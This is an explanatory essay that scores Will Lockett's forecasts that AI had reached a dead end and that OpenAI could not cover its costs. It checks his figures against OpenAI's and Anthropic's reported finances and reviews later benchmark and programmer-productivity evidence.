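# Will Lockett's predictions about AI and what happened next

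## Who is Will Lockett, and what did he predict about AI?

Will Lockett is a British freelance writer on technology, electric vehicles, energy and artificial intelligence. He argues that generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) costs far more to build and run than it can earn. He thinks the technology has stopped improving in the ways that would change this, and that investors are keeping the industry going with money they will not get back. His main example is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Better-known skeptics, including the writer Ed Zitron and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, hold related views.

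Lockett used to write for Freethink, an online magazine about new technology. He now publishes a newsletter, Planet Earth & Beyond, and posts on the blogging site Medium under the name wlockett. Reletter's *Planet Earth & Beyond*, a directory entry from around the time of the COP29 climate talks in November 2024, lists 380 issues and a daily schedule. In it Lockett describes himself as a climate and politics journalist who is "pissed off that the world is burning, corrupt and broken". AI is one of several subjects he covers. The four latest issues in the entry include one about diamonds, one about COP29, and two about AI, titled "AI Leaders Are Getting Utterly Desperate" and "I'm Now Terrified of AI, And You Should Be Too". Those two titles can both be fair, since a product can do harm and lose money at the same time. But a writer who publishes a piece a day in that tone makes a lot of judgments,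 which are harder to check than forecasts.

### The two main posts

Lockett published "AI Has Officially Hit A Dead End" apparently by early 2025. The evidence for the date is Rafe Brena's reply, *AI Isn’t ‘Hitting A Wall.” Here Is Why*, which quotes Lockett's title and discusses DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap model startled investors in January 2025, and o3, which OpenAI had announced the month before. Brena used the title as an example of pessimism about AI, contrasted it with the writer Paul Pallaghy's claim that o3 was "beyond human", and asked which of them was right. But Brena chose an essay by Jano le Roux to rebut in detail, because le Roux stated his arguments up front and then tried to support each one.

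o3 was a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Models of that kind were only months old when the post appeared, so anyone who declared a dead end that winter was assuming, knowingly or not, that the new method would not achieve much.

The second post, "You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Is", came out in October 2025. In it, Lockett turned from the technology to OpenAI's finances and argued that the company's revenue was growing too slowly to catch up with its costs. Part of his reasoning is known from passages that readers quoted in online arguments about the post. Alberto Romero, who also writes about AI, published a different article under the same title in November 2025, which is not evidence for or against Lockett's claims.

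### The argument, step by step

Lockett's argument starts with hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. Someone has to find these errors and repair the damage, and he argues that this work costs more than the AI saves, citing studies of AI at work. In a passage that readers quoted, he wrote that for generative AI to earn revenue by helping workers at scale, "it needs to cut 'hallucinations' down to basically zero".

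That sounds like an absurdly high bar, and a little arithmetic (not Lockett's own) shows where it comes from and where it fails. Take a task that a person can do unaided in H minutes. With AI, the person spends A minutes giving instructions and V minutes checking the result, and in a share p of cases spends a further F minutes putting it right. Then:

time saved = H − (A + V + p × F)

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, writing the instructions for the AI takes 5 minutes, and a bad result means spending another 60 minutes redoing the work. If checking takes 15 minutes, the AI saves time on average as long as it fails less than two times in three. If checking takes 50 minutes, because the only way to check a summary of a contract is to read the contract, the AI has to fail less than about one time in twelve. If checking takes the full hour, the AI can't save time unless its error rate is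 low enough for people to stop checking, which is Lockett's "basically zero". Errors that the checker misses make things worse, since they can do far more damage than the task was worth.

So his premise is strong for work that is slow to verify but weak for much software, which a programmer can check quickly by running the code and seeing whether it passes its tests. The formula also leaves out work that people wouldn't have done without AI. One programmer answered the quoted passage by saying that AI let him do things every day that he would never have had time for otherwise. For a script that nobody would have written, the few minutes it took should be compared with the script's value, not with H.

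Lockett then turns from errors to prices, arguing that if AI's savings are small or negative, businesses will not pay enough for it to justify the investment. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a skeptical blogger's running list of signs that the AI boom is about to deflate, reprints estimates of the revenue needed, gathered by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University. Analysts at the bank J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. Consultants at Bain put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion a year. These estimates differ by a factor of three, so the target is uncertain, but businesses would have to pay for AI on a very large scale to meet even the lower one, and a tool that saves each worker a little time could be popular and still fall short.

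Next, Lockett expects revenue growth to slow while costs keep climbing. An AI company has to pay for the computing that answers each customer's requests and trains its next model, and it commits to much of that spending years ahead. *Portents Of Doom* quotes an investment writer called Groundbreaker, who describes OpenAI's computing contracts as "take-or-pay", meaning the company owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Under such contracts, even growth that would be strong for an ordinary business can be too slow to cover the costs.

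The rest of Lockett's case depends on the claim in his earlier title, that the technology has reached a dead end. His complaint about errors describes the models of a particular moment, so it supports a prediction about the future only if later models are not much better. If better models made errors rare and easy to spot, workers would save time, businesses would pay more and revenue could catch up.

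The last step in Lockett's argument concerns the investors who pay the difference. He says they are funding a future that will not come. He needs a reason why they would stop, and Groundbreaker supplies a plausible one. A company that cannot cover its bills from earnings has to raise new money, and investors keep providing it only if each round values the company more highly than the last. Trouble can therefore begin well before customers leave, if growth disappoints the investors who priced the previous round. But investors who still believe in the company's long-term prospects can accept a lower valuation, or a richer company can step in, so a struggling OpenAI might shrink or be bought rather than vanish.

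Lockett's conclusion could also come true for a reason unrelated to AI's errors. AI could be useful and still make little money for the companies that build it, because rivals sell something similar for less. *Portents Of Doom* reports that in 2026, sending a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to DeepSeek's V4-Pro model and getting a million back cost $5.22, compared with $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If this kind of price competition caused OpenAI to fail, Lockett would be right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. A reader who had trusted his reasoning and refused to use AI at work would have drawn the wrong lesson, even though the forecast was correct.

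### The financial terms

Lockett and his critics often talk past each other by using different measures of the same company. Four of them come up repeatedly:

- **Run rate** is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which is not the same as the revenue a company earned over a year.
- **Net loss** is all costs minus all revenue in a period, including accounting charges that use no cash.
- **Cash burn** is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in, which new funding or savings must cover.
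- **Capital expenditure** is spending on long-lived assets, which in this industry mainly means data centers and chips.

An invented company shows how much these figures can differ. Its monthly revenue rises steadily from $200 million in January to $1 billion in December, when it can announce a run rate of $12 billion, although its revenue for the year was only $7.2 billion. It spent $9 billion on salaries, electricity and other running costs, and another $10 billion on chips that it expects to last five years. Accountants spread the price of the chips over those five years, so only $2 billion counts as a cost this year and the net loss is $3.8 billion. The cash burn is $11.8 billion because the company paid for the chips up front. If it also gave its staff $3 billion in shares, the net loss would rise to $6.8 billion, but the cash burn would not change.

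Optimists can honestly quote the $12 billion figure, and pessimists the $11.8 billion. Cash burn matters most for Lockett's prediction about investors, because a company can report losses for years but fails when it cannot pay its bills. Comparing run rate with earlier run rates, not with a full year's revenue, is a fair way to tell whether growth is slowing.

Capital expenditure needs extra care because much of it appears in other companies' accounts. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so the firms that own the data centers record the capital expenditure and OpenAI records a running cost. *Portents Of Doom* summarizes another distortion, which the short-seller Jim Chanos has pointed out. The buyer of a chip spreads the expense over about five years, while the seller books all the revenue in the year of the sale, so when the two companies are taken together, the boom looks more profitable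 in its early years than it is. Income from outside a company's operations can also make profits look better. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of such income in the first quarter of 2026, much of it paper gains on investments, according to an analysis by Baolian Wang that the same blog post quotes. Wang estimated that this raised the quarterly earnings of the S&P 500 share index by about 12%.

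### How to score the predictions

Three questions apply to each of Lockett's predictions.

1. Did he read the evidence of the day correctly?
2. Did the outcome he predicted occur?
3. If it did not, has its deadline passed, or did it have none?

The first question must be answered using only what the public could know when he wrote. It would be unfair to fault him for failing to foresee in October 2025 a model that came out in 2026, or to credit him with foresight because a later leak happened to match a figure he had misread. Treating the second question separately also allows for bad luck, since a forecaster can read the accounts correctly and still miss the outcome if investors are more patient than anyone expected.

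For the second question, the wording of each claim matters. "AI Has Officially Hit A Dead End" is in the present tense, so it needs no deadline. If models went on to improve substantially at the things Lockett said they could not do, the claim was wrong when he made it. "Screwed" is much vaguer and could mean bankruptcy, a forced sale, a funding round at a lower valuation or a few bad years. The reading that best fits his argument is that OpenAI would become unable to raise the money it needs to cover its costs. Large losses alone would not meet that standard, because OpenAI already had them when he wrote.

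The third question matters because neither title gives a date, so either side could declare victory too early. A prediction with no deadline isn't refuted just because a crash hasn't happened yet, but it shouldn't get credit just because one is still possible. Someone who forecasts a crash every year will eventually be right, but a reader who acted on the first warning may have lost a lot by then. The fair mark for such a prediction is "unresolved", with a note on which way the evidence has moved since.

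## Did OpenAI's revenue and costs go the way he said?

In a passage that readers quoted from his October 2025 post, Lockett wrote that OpenAI's revenue would rise by $3.1 billion (56%) in 2025 while its operating costs rose by $24.1 billion, or $7.77 for every new dollar of revenue. His cost figure was nearly right, but his revenue figure was much too low. Costs actually rose by about $2.30 for every new dollar of revenue.

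### Where the $7.77 came from

A $3.1 billion rise of 56% implies revenue of about $5.5 billion in 2024 and $8.6 billion in 2025. Press reports that autumn put OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $4.3 billion, so Lockett almost certainly doubled that figure to get $8.6 billion. Doubling a half-year figure means assuming that sales stop growing in July, which was an odd assumption about a company that had already earned more in six months than in all of 2024.

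OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, not the $5.5 billion Lockett gave. He may have mistaken a run rate from late 2024 for the year's revenue. His 2024 figure was too high and his later figure was too low, so growth looked slower than it was.

In June 2026, Ed Zitron published the full 2025 figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times had verified. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gave revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, up from $3.7 billion and $12.48 billion the year before. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, repeated the numbers but was wary of leaks and expected a share listing to reveal the final figures. The table below replaces Lockett's inputs with the real ones, one at a time.

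| Figures used ($ billion) | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue | Rise in costs | New cost per new dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockett's own | 5.5 | 8.6 | 24.1 | $7.77 |
| Correct 2024 revenue | 3.7 | 8.6 | 24.1 | $4.92 |
| Correct revenue in both years | 3.7 | 13.07 | 24.1 | $2.57 |
| Correct revenue and costs | 3.7 | 13.07 | 21.5 | $2.30 |

Lockett could have avoided the wrong 2024 figure, because the press had already reported the right one. Correcting that figure is enough to cut his ratio by more than a third. Even from his own base of $5.5 billion, revenue grew by about 138%, not 56%, and his cost forecast works out at about $3.20 per extra dollar of revenue.

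Lockett's bigger mistake was to assume that revenue would stay flat in the second half of the year. OpenAI took in about $8.8 billion in those six months, twice as much as in the first half. That summer, it had told investors to expect $13 billion in sales for the year, according to documents that Fortune (2025) described in November, a month after Lockett's post. He may not have known about that forecast, but he had no good reason to assume zero growth.

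Lockett's cost forecast was about 12% too high. It was closer to the audited accounts than OpenAI's own forecast of roughly $22 billion in spending for the year. Much of the gap between OpenAI's forecast and the accounts probably comes from non-cash costs.

### How much of the loss was cash?

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, most of it not cash. The costs of running the business exceeded revenue by $20.9 billion, which is its operating loss. OpenAI also recorded a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants. Part of the total loss was assigned to other owners, and OpenAI's share was the remaining $38.5 billion.

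The charge grew because OpenAI's valuation rose. Until OpenAI restructured in late 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into a stake. US accounting rules treat such rights as a liability, so OpenAI had to book the increase in their value as a loss. A source for FT中文网's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, an article on the Financial Times's Chinese site, put the charge at roughly $30 billion, perhaps counting only OpenAI's own share of it, and did not expect it to recur. The source said the loss was $8 billion excluding that charge, share-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, also gives $8 billion as the year's cash burn.

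Lockett forecast operating costs, which exclude the big charge, so the charge has no bearing on whether his forecast was right. Operating costs include share pay and the Microsoft credits. It is fair to count both, because share pay gives staff part of the company and OpenAI will need cash for the same computing once the credits run out. But the $8 billion is a better guide to how fast OpenAI was using up its cash in 2025, and it is close to the $9 billion loss the company had told investors to expect.

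The charge also distorts the comparison in Zitron's headline. Net losses grew nearly eightfold, but operating losses grew by a factor of 2.4 while revenue grew by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI's losses were growing in dollars, as Lockett said, but its operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

### What the extra costs paid for

Lockett's ratio divides the growth in all of OpenAI's costs by the growth in its revenue. Most of those costs do not come from answering customers' requests, so the ratio does not mean that OpenAI spent $7.77 to deliver a dollar's worth of ChatGPT. The audited figures show where the extra money went.

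| Cost ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | Rise | Rise per new dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers ("cost of revenue") | 2.65 | 7.50 | 4.85 | $0.52 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 11.37 | $1.21 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 4.62 | $0.49 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.66 | $0.07 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.00 | 21.52 | $2.30 |

For each new dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent 52 cents on serving customers and more than twice as much on research and development. Over half of the research and development budget went to Microsoft, most likely for training models, Zitron thinks.

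Outside estimates also suggest that OpenAI earns more from its customers than it spends on the computing to serve them. The accounts imply that 43% of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts this margin at 33%. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated about 30% for GPT-5 and the other models that OpenAI sold alongside it. After Epoch AI added the other costs of the business, except research and development, those models roughly broke even on about $6 billion of revenue. But OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of that revenue, which would turn break-even into a loss of around $1.2 billion. So selling existing models was close to covering its costs, leaving little to train new ones.

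Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has a defense of this pattern, which Dubach (2025) sets out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and then earns $200 million. It has doubled its money. But if the company spends $1 billion on the next model in the year when the first one is earning, its accounts show a loss of $800 million. If the second model also doubles its money and the third costs $10 billion, the loss grows to $8 billion. Every model is a good investment, yet the company reports larger and larger losses until it stops raising its training budget. (The example leaves out the cost of serving customers.)

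The argument depends on each model having enough time to earn back its cost. Dubach points out that it fails if free alternatives catch up within months. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, has the same worry. Interviewed for *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he described labs paying more for each round of training while cheaper competitors quickly copied the gains. He expected revenue to rise with each model, but perhaps not by enough, and thought that with so much debt, a small miscalculation could ruin a company. Ho held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares that he couldn't yet sell, so he had little to gain from talking the price down.

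OpenAI therefore can't stop training models to show a profit, because it would lose its customers once a rival had something better. Lockett was right to count the cost of training, even though we can learn little from it about the profit on each sale.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that it reached $10 billion in the third. The company expects $35 billion for the full year, which would be about 168% growth, and $105 billion in 2027.

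OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged since September and nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. A quarter at that rate brings in $12.5 billion, enough to bring the year's total to roughly the expected $35 billion. But to earn $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to average more than twice that rate over the year.

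This stall is the closest OpenAI has come to the slow growth that Lockett predicted. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, links it to how well the company's models were received. GPT-6 was popular when it came out in September, and third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter. GPT-6.2, released in November, got a lukewarm reception, and consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had hoped. The two flat months show how much the company relies on each new model being popular, but they are too few to show that growth has ended.

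OpenAI's costs have climbed faster than it planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In February, it had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. Cash burn has roughly doubled relative to revenue, from about 61 cents per dollar in 2025 to $1.29. The third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the loss for all of 2025. Lockett's forecast looks closer to OpenAI's cash burn in the year after his post than to its cash burn in the year he was forecasting.

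Anthropic's results count against his wider claim that generative AI cannot earn enough to cover its costs. Its revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, when it also had positive adjusted operating income, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, so it is not net profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, and an operating loss of $567 million, 虎嗅网 reported. It lost about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost $1.35.

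Anthropic's net loss was almost $42 billion in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but its operating losses were much smaller. Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss in one quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. At least $28 billion of Anthropic's 2025 net loss must therefore have come from something other than running the business. Quoting the $42 billion as money spent on AI is the same mistake as quoting OpenAI's $38.5 billion that way.

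Investors have treated the two companies very differently this autumn. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Later sales of extra shares took the total to $93.5 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. By early December, however, the company was worth $1.4 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion at listing.

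OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June it filed confidentially to go public. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is trying to raise more money privately, but has cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it wants from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion, according to 虎嗅网. Even the lower valuation is well above March's, so OpenAI has not yet had to raise money at a lower valuation than in its previous round. But two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly.

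### Didn't Amazon and Uber lose money too?

People often answer Lockett by pointing out that Amazon and Uber lost money for years and then became very profitable. Amazon reported its first full-year profit for 2003, nine years after its founding, and Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023, fourteen years after its founding. Early losses don't doom a company, but OpenAI can follow the same path only if extra sales bring in more than they cost and it can pay its bills until sales are large enough to make it profitable.

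OpenAI passes the test on sales, though not by as much as a typical software company would. Every answer uses computing, so a customer who asks twice as many questions costs more to serve. Most of its users also pay nothing. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June, according to Garfinkle, and 100 million paying users in December. Advertising could help pay for the users who don't, but its run rate is only about $3 billion, or 6% of the total.

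It is harder to say whether OpenAI can pay its bills for long enough. Uber lost roughly $30 billion before it turned a profit, and OpenAI's operating losses came to about the same amount over 2024 and 2025 alone. Uber could also save money fairly quickly by offering fewer discounts, but OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing through 2030. Tolomia (2026) reported in *An AI critic is warning that OpenAI's failure would be the Lehman...* that Zitron, who expects the company to collapse and drag down the stock market, gets nearly the same figure by adding up its obligations to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, OpenAI would need almost 19 years to take in that much.

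Anthropic has committed even more, with $900.9 billion of infrastructure spending listed in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic's sales cover nearly all of its current costs, but it too is betting on years of rapid growth. The comparison with Amazon and Uber shows that Lockett's conclusion doesn't follow from losses alone, but neither company made commitments this large, so his argument about growth and costs remains unanswered.

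### Will OpenAI run out of cash by mid-2027?

Sebastian Mallaby, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a similar warning in January 2026, predicting that OpenAI could run out of money within 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* summarizes his reasons. He thought the technology would last. In theory, investors fund a company until it makes a profit, but he thought AI companies were burning cash too fast for that. Microsoft and Meta could wait because they had other profitable businesses, but OpenAI had none. He said most people used free chatbots and would switch if theirs added advertisements or limits, though he expected switching to get harder as AI agents gathered more information about their users.

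Mallaby's arithmetic was sound when he wrote. According to Zitron, OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion of assets, almost half of it in cash. That cash would have lasted about a year at the rate OpenAI forecast in February, but only six or seven months at the rate it actually spent in 2026. If Mallaby proves to be wrong, it will be because he misjudged the investors, who agreed to put in another $122 billion two months after his warning.

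His deadline has not passed, but the evidence is now against him. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Its expected burn for all of 2026 plus half of 2027 is $65 billion, so it should burn far less than that between the end of September and mid-2027. Unless much of the $130 billion is hard to turn into cash, or spending jumps again, OpenAI will get past the deadline even if the current funding round fails.

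OpenAI's funding is less secure from 2028 onward. In a July presentation, the company expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Dina. If that total still holds, about $193 billion of it falls in 2028 and later. If OpenAI burns $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026, it would enter 2028 with roughly $75 billion and need well over $100 billion more from investors or lenders. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, so it depends heavily on the share listing it plans for the first half of 2027.

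## Did AI stop improving, and do its errors cancel its benefits?

AI has kept improving since Lockett's "dead end" post, and models are now much better at exams, paid work and mathematics. His other technical claim was that AI has to make almost no errors before it saves anyone work. That is true of some jobs but false of many others.

### Why a dead end looked plausible

Until 2024, AI companies improved their models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that prediction errors shrink smoothly as models, data and computing grow. For computing, their formula was roughly:

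prediction error = constant × computing^(−0.05)

Even if this formula holds perfectly, each cut of about 11% in the error takes ten times as much computing as the one before. Nobody knew how much more useful each cut would make a model.

In November 2024, people inside the industry began to say the gains were slowing. Georgetown Law summarized a Reuters report in which leading AI scientists and sources at OpenAI described serious limits to the old approach. Bloomberg reported that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, had fallen short of the company's hopes. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus also quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed some skepticism about whether the trend would last. Their doubts are more credible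 because both men had a lot to gain from optimism about AI.

Lockett had evidence that one method was producing less improvement for the money. But OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

### How reasoning models work

Developers make a reasoning model by training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on problems with answers that a computer can check. In a simple version, the model writes 16 solutions to a math problem, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the four correct solutions more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. Each solution is weighted by the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.75 for a correct solution and 0.25 for a wrong one.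 After many thousands of problems, the model more often uses methods that tend to work, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for it to copy. For programming problems, automatic tests replace the answer key.

The second change is to use more computing power while the model answers. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning or try a problem several times. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Repeated attempts only help if there is a way to pick out a good one, which is easy when the task is to write a program that has tests but hard when it is to write a business plan.

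Extra thinking time has diminishing returns too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's newest public model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task at its highest setting. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a test of whether code is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. The highest setting cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than the cheaper setting below it. But at an even lower setting, which cost $6.72, Fable 5.2 nearly matched the best result of Claude Opus 5.5, which had cost $12.82. Better models can therefore make the same result cheaper, even when extra thinking time has stopped helping.

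Many people doubted that the new training would help outside math and code, where answers are easy to check. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that the new training produced focused gains on benchmarks instead of the broad leaps of earlier years. That was a reasonable reading of GPT-5, and it was tested over the following fifteen months.

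### What the later results show

| Date | Humanity's Last Exam, best score | Remote Labor Index, best score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | |
| September 2025 | below 30% | |
| October 2025 | | 2.5% |
| April 2026 | 64.7% (with tools) | |
| Mid-2026 | | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 74.2% (with tools) | 41.3% |

The exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced it, gives the 8% figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the September figure, and the latest one comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tools such as web search account for only a small part of the rise. The April model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without them, according to a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the model had web access, the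 testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on one of those sites.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had faulty official answers. Such errors make it hard to compare models near the top, but they can't explain a rise from 8% to 74%, since a wrong answer key mostly lowers the scores of models that answer correctly.

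The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of Lockett's argument than exams are, because it uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out two months later.

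Better equipment explains some of the earlier rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the mid-2026 models had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticize drafts. A paying customer could use the same equipment, so those gains still count. The gains also came largely in work that has no answer key, where the doubters had expected little progress.

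The strongest single result came from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI was not at a dead end in early 2025, since it helped to settle one of the most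 famous problems in mathematics less than two years later.

Some people may have noticed little change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the freelance result a large and important gain, but did not find the model noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses. The model still cannot complete most freelance projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

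Hallucinations haven't gone away either. When Fable 5.1 failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6% for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One reason is that most of the tests developers use give no credit for "I don't know", as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. A model can therefore answer many more questions correctly than its predecessor and be no more likely to decline the ones it can't answer.

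### Did AI slow programmers down?

Lockett's claim about errors rests partly on a trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor.

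The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval for the increase ran from 2% to 39%, so a slowdown was likely but its size was very uncertain.

The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but weaker evidence for Lockett's explanation. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task that takes 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, review and cleanup would account for about 11 of those minutes, and the task would still take 108 without them. Bad suggestions also waste the time spent asking for them, so errors probably wasted more time than those 11 minutes. But these programmers already knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the researchers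 warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

In an earlier randomized trial, by contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

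METR considers these numbers unreliable because AI had become too popular to study this way. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The missing tasks were likely the ones where AI helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speedups of 5% to 25%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to produce high estimates.

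Programmers report much larger gains, with the median respondent to a survey METR (2026) published in May claiming to work three times as fast with AI. After the first trial, that figure can't be taken at face value, and METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. It seems safest to conclude that AI sped programmers up modestly on average by late 2025, which is still enough to make the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to AI in general.

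### How many errors can a useful tool make?

Suppose AI saves 60 minutes on a task when it works, checking the result takes 10 minutes, and a failure costs another 60. If AI fails 40% of the time, which is terrible by the standards of most software, the average gain is still:

60 − 10 − 0.4 × 60 = 26 minutes

If checking takes an hour, as long as doing the work, the same failure rate means a loss of 24 minutes per task. Lockett's demand for almost no errors makes sense for that kind of work.

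The example assumes that the person catches every failure. If each missed failure adds another ten hours of work, perhaps because a wrong figure reaches a client, then missing one failure in nine erases the 26-minute gain. This is the best version of Lockett's argument, and it depends less on how often AI fails than on how easy the failures are to spot.

Workplace evidence fits this pattern. In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with novices gaining the most. The tasks were standardized, so workers could judge the assistant's suggestions quickly. According to MIT Sloan, businesses have mostly adopted AI for work that is quick to check.

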